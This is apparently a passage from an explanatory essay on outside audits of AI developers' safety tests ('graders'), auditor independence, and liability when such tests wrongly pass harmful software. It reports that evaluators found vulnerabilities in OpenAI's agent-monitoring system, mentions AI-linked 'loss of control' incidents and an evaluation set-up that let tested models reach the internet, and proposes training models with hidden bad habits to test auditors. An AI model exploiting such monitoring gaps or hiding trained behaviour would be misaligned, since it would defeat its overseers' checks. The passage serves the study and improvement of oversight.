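| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

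Transluce's assignment is to audit graders. OpenAI relies on its alignment tests when it argues that a model is safe, so someone needs to find out which kinds of bad behaviour those tests would miss. A second assessment, planned for early 2027, would also cover how the results inform decisions to release a model.

thezvi thinks these agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. They are brief pilots, they limit whom the evaluators can talk to, and none includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also call them a retreat. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls them a first phase, with further work inside the company to follow.

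An earlier pilot at OpenAI shows why outside audits of graders are worth having. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own what it had removed.

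### Who checks the auditors

An auditor is also a grader, and it can accept a company it should reject. The most obvious concern is independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet its first embedded evaluator was Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two firms already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are still unsettled.

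The laboratories also choose who evaluates them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of this kind, and that their methods often differ. The laboratories help write the standards too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design valid outside evaluations, including evaluations of OpenAI itself.

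An independent auditor can still make mistakes. The three outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), their report acknowledged that these agents were much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Auditors' test set-ups can also be faulty, and Irregular's let the models it was testing for OpenAI reach the public internet.

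Seeded faults would work for testing auditors as well as reviewers. A regulator could ask a developer to train a model with a hidden bad habit, then see whether the auditor finds it. One success would prove little, since even an auditor that finds ten hidden habits out of ten could have a miss rate as high as 26 per cent. The test would still replace some trust in the auditor's reputation with a measurement. It should give the auditor the same access and time as a real assessment, because an auditor that can find a fault in four months may miss it in six weeks.

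### Who bears the loss when a grader was wrong

Suppose a function passes the login tests but writes every password to a log file, and thieves find the file. The customers and the programmer's company bear the first losses. Who pays in the end depends on the law and the company's contracts.

In the earlier example, a $100 review saved the company $40 on average, or $240 counting its customers' losses. The review becomes worth its cost if the company has to compensate those customers. Some American courts judge negligence by a similar comparison, asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. By that test, skipping the review would be negligent. But estimating the $240 requires knowing how often the tests accept wrong work and how often a reviewer catches it. A company that never measured either would struggle to show that it had been careful.

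The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation from the maker of a defective program without proving negligence, for example if the program injures them or destroys their personal data. A company can't use the directive to recover its own lost income, so the programmer's employer would have to rely on its contract with the agent's vendor. Software contracts commonly limit such claims.

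Public authorities can also sue. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations about a developer's conduct, so even if the state wins, the case may not settle who is responsible when a bad patch passes an ordinary company's tests.

Liability could also extend to whoever supplied the grader. An auditor that had to pay for part of the harm it failed to prevent would have a reason to test its own methods, but also to charge more or promise to examine less.

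No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. If a false pass costs customers $10 million and the company has $2 million, the customers bear most of the loss whatever a court decides. The company could buy insurance, and the insurer would have its own reason to ask for the number of clean runs and the grader's false-pass rate before the agent starts.
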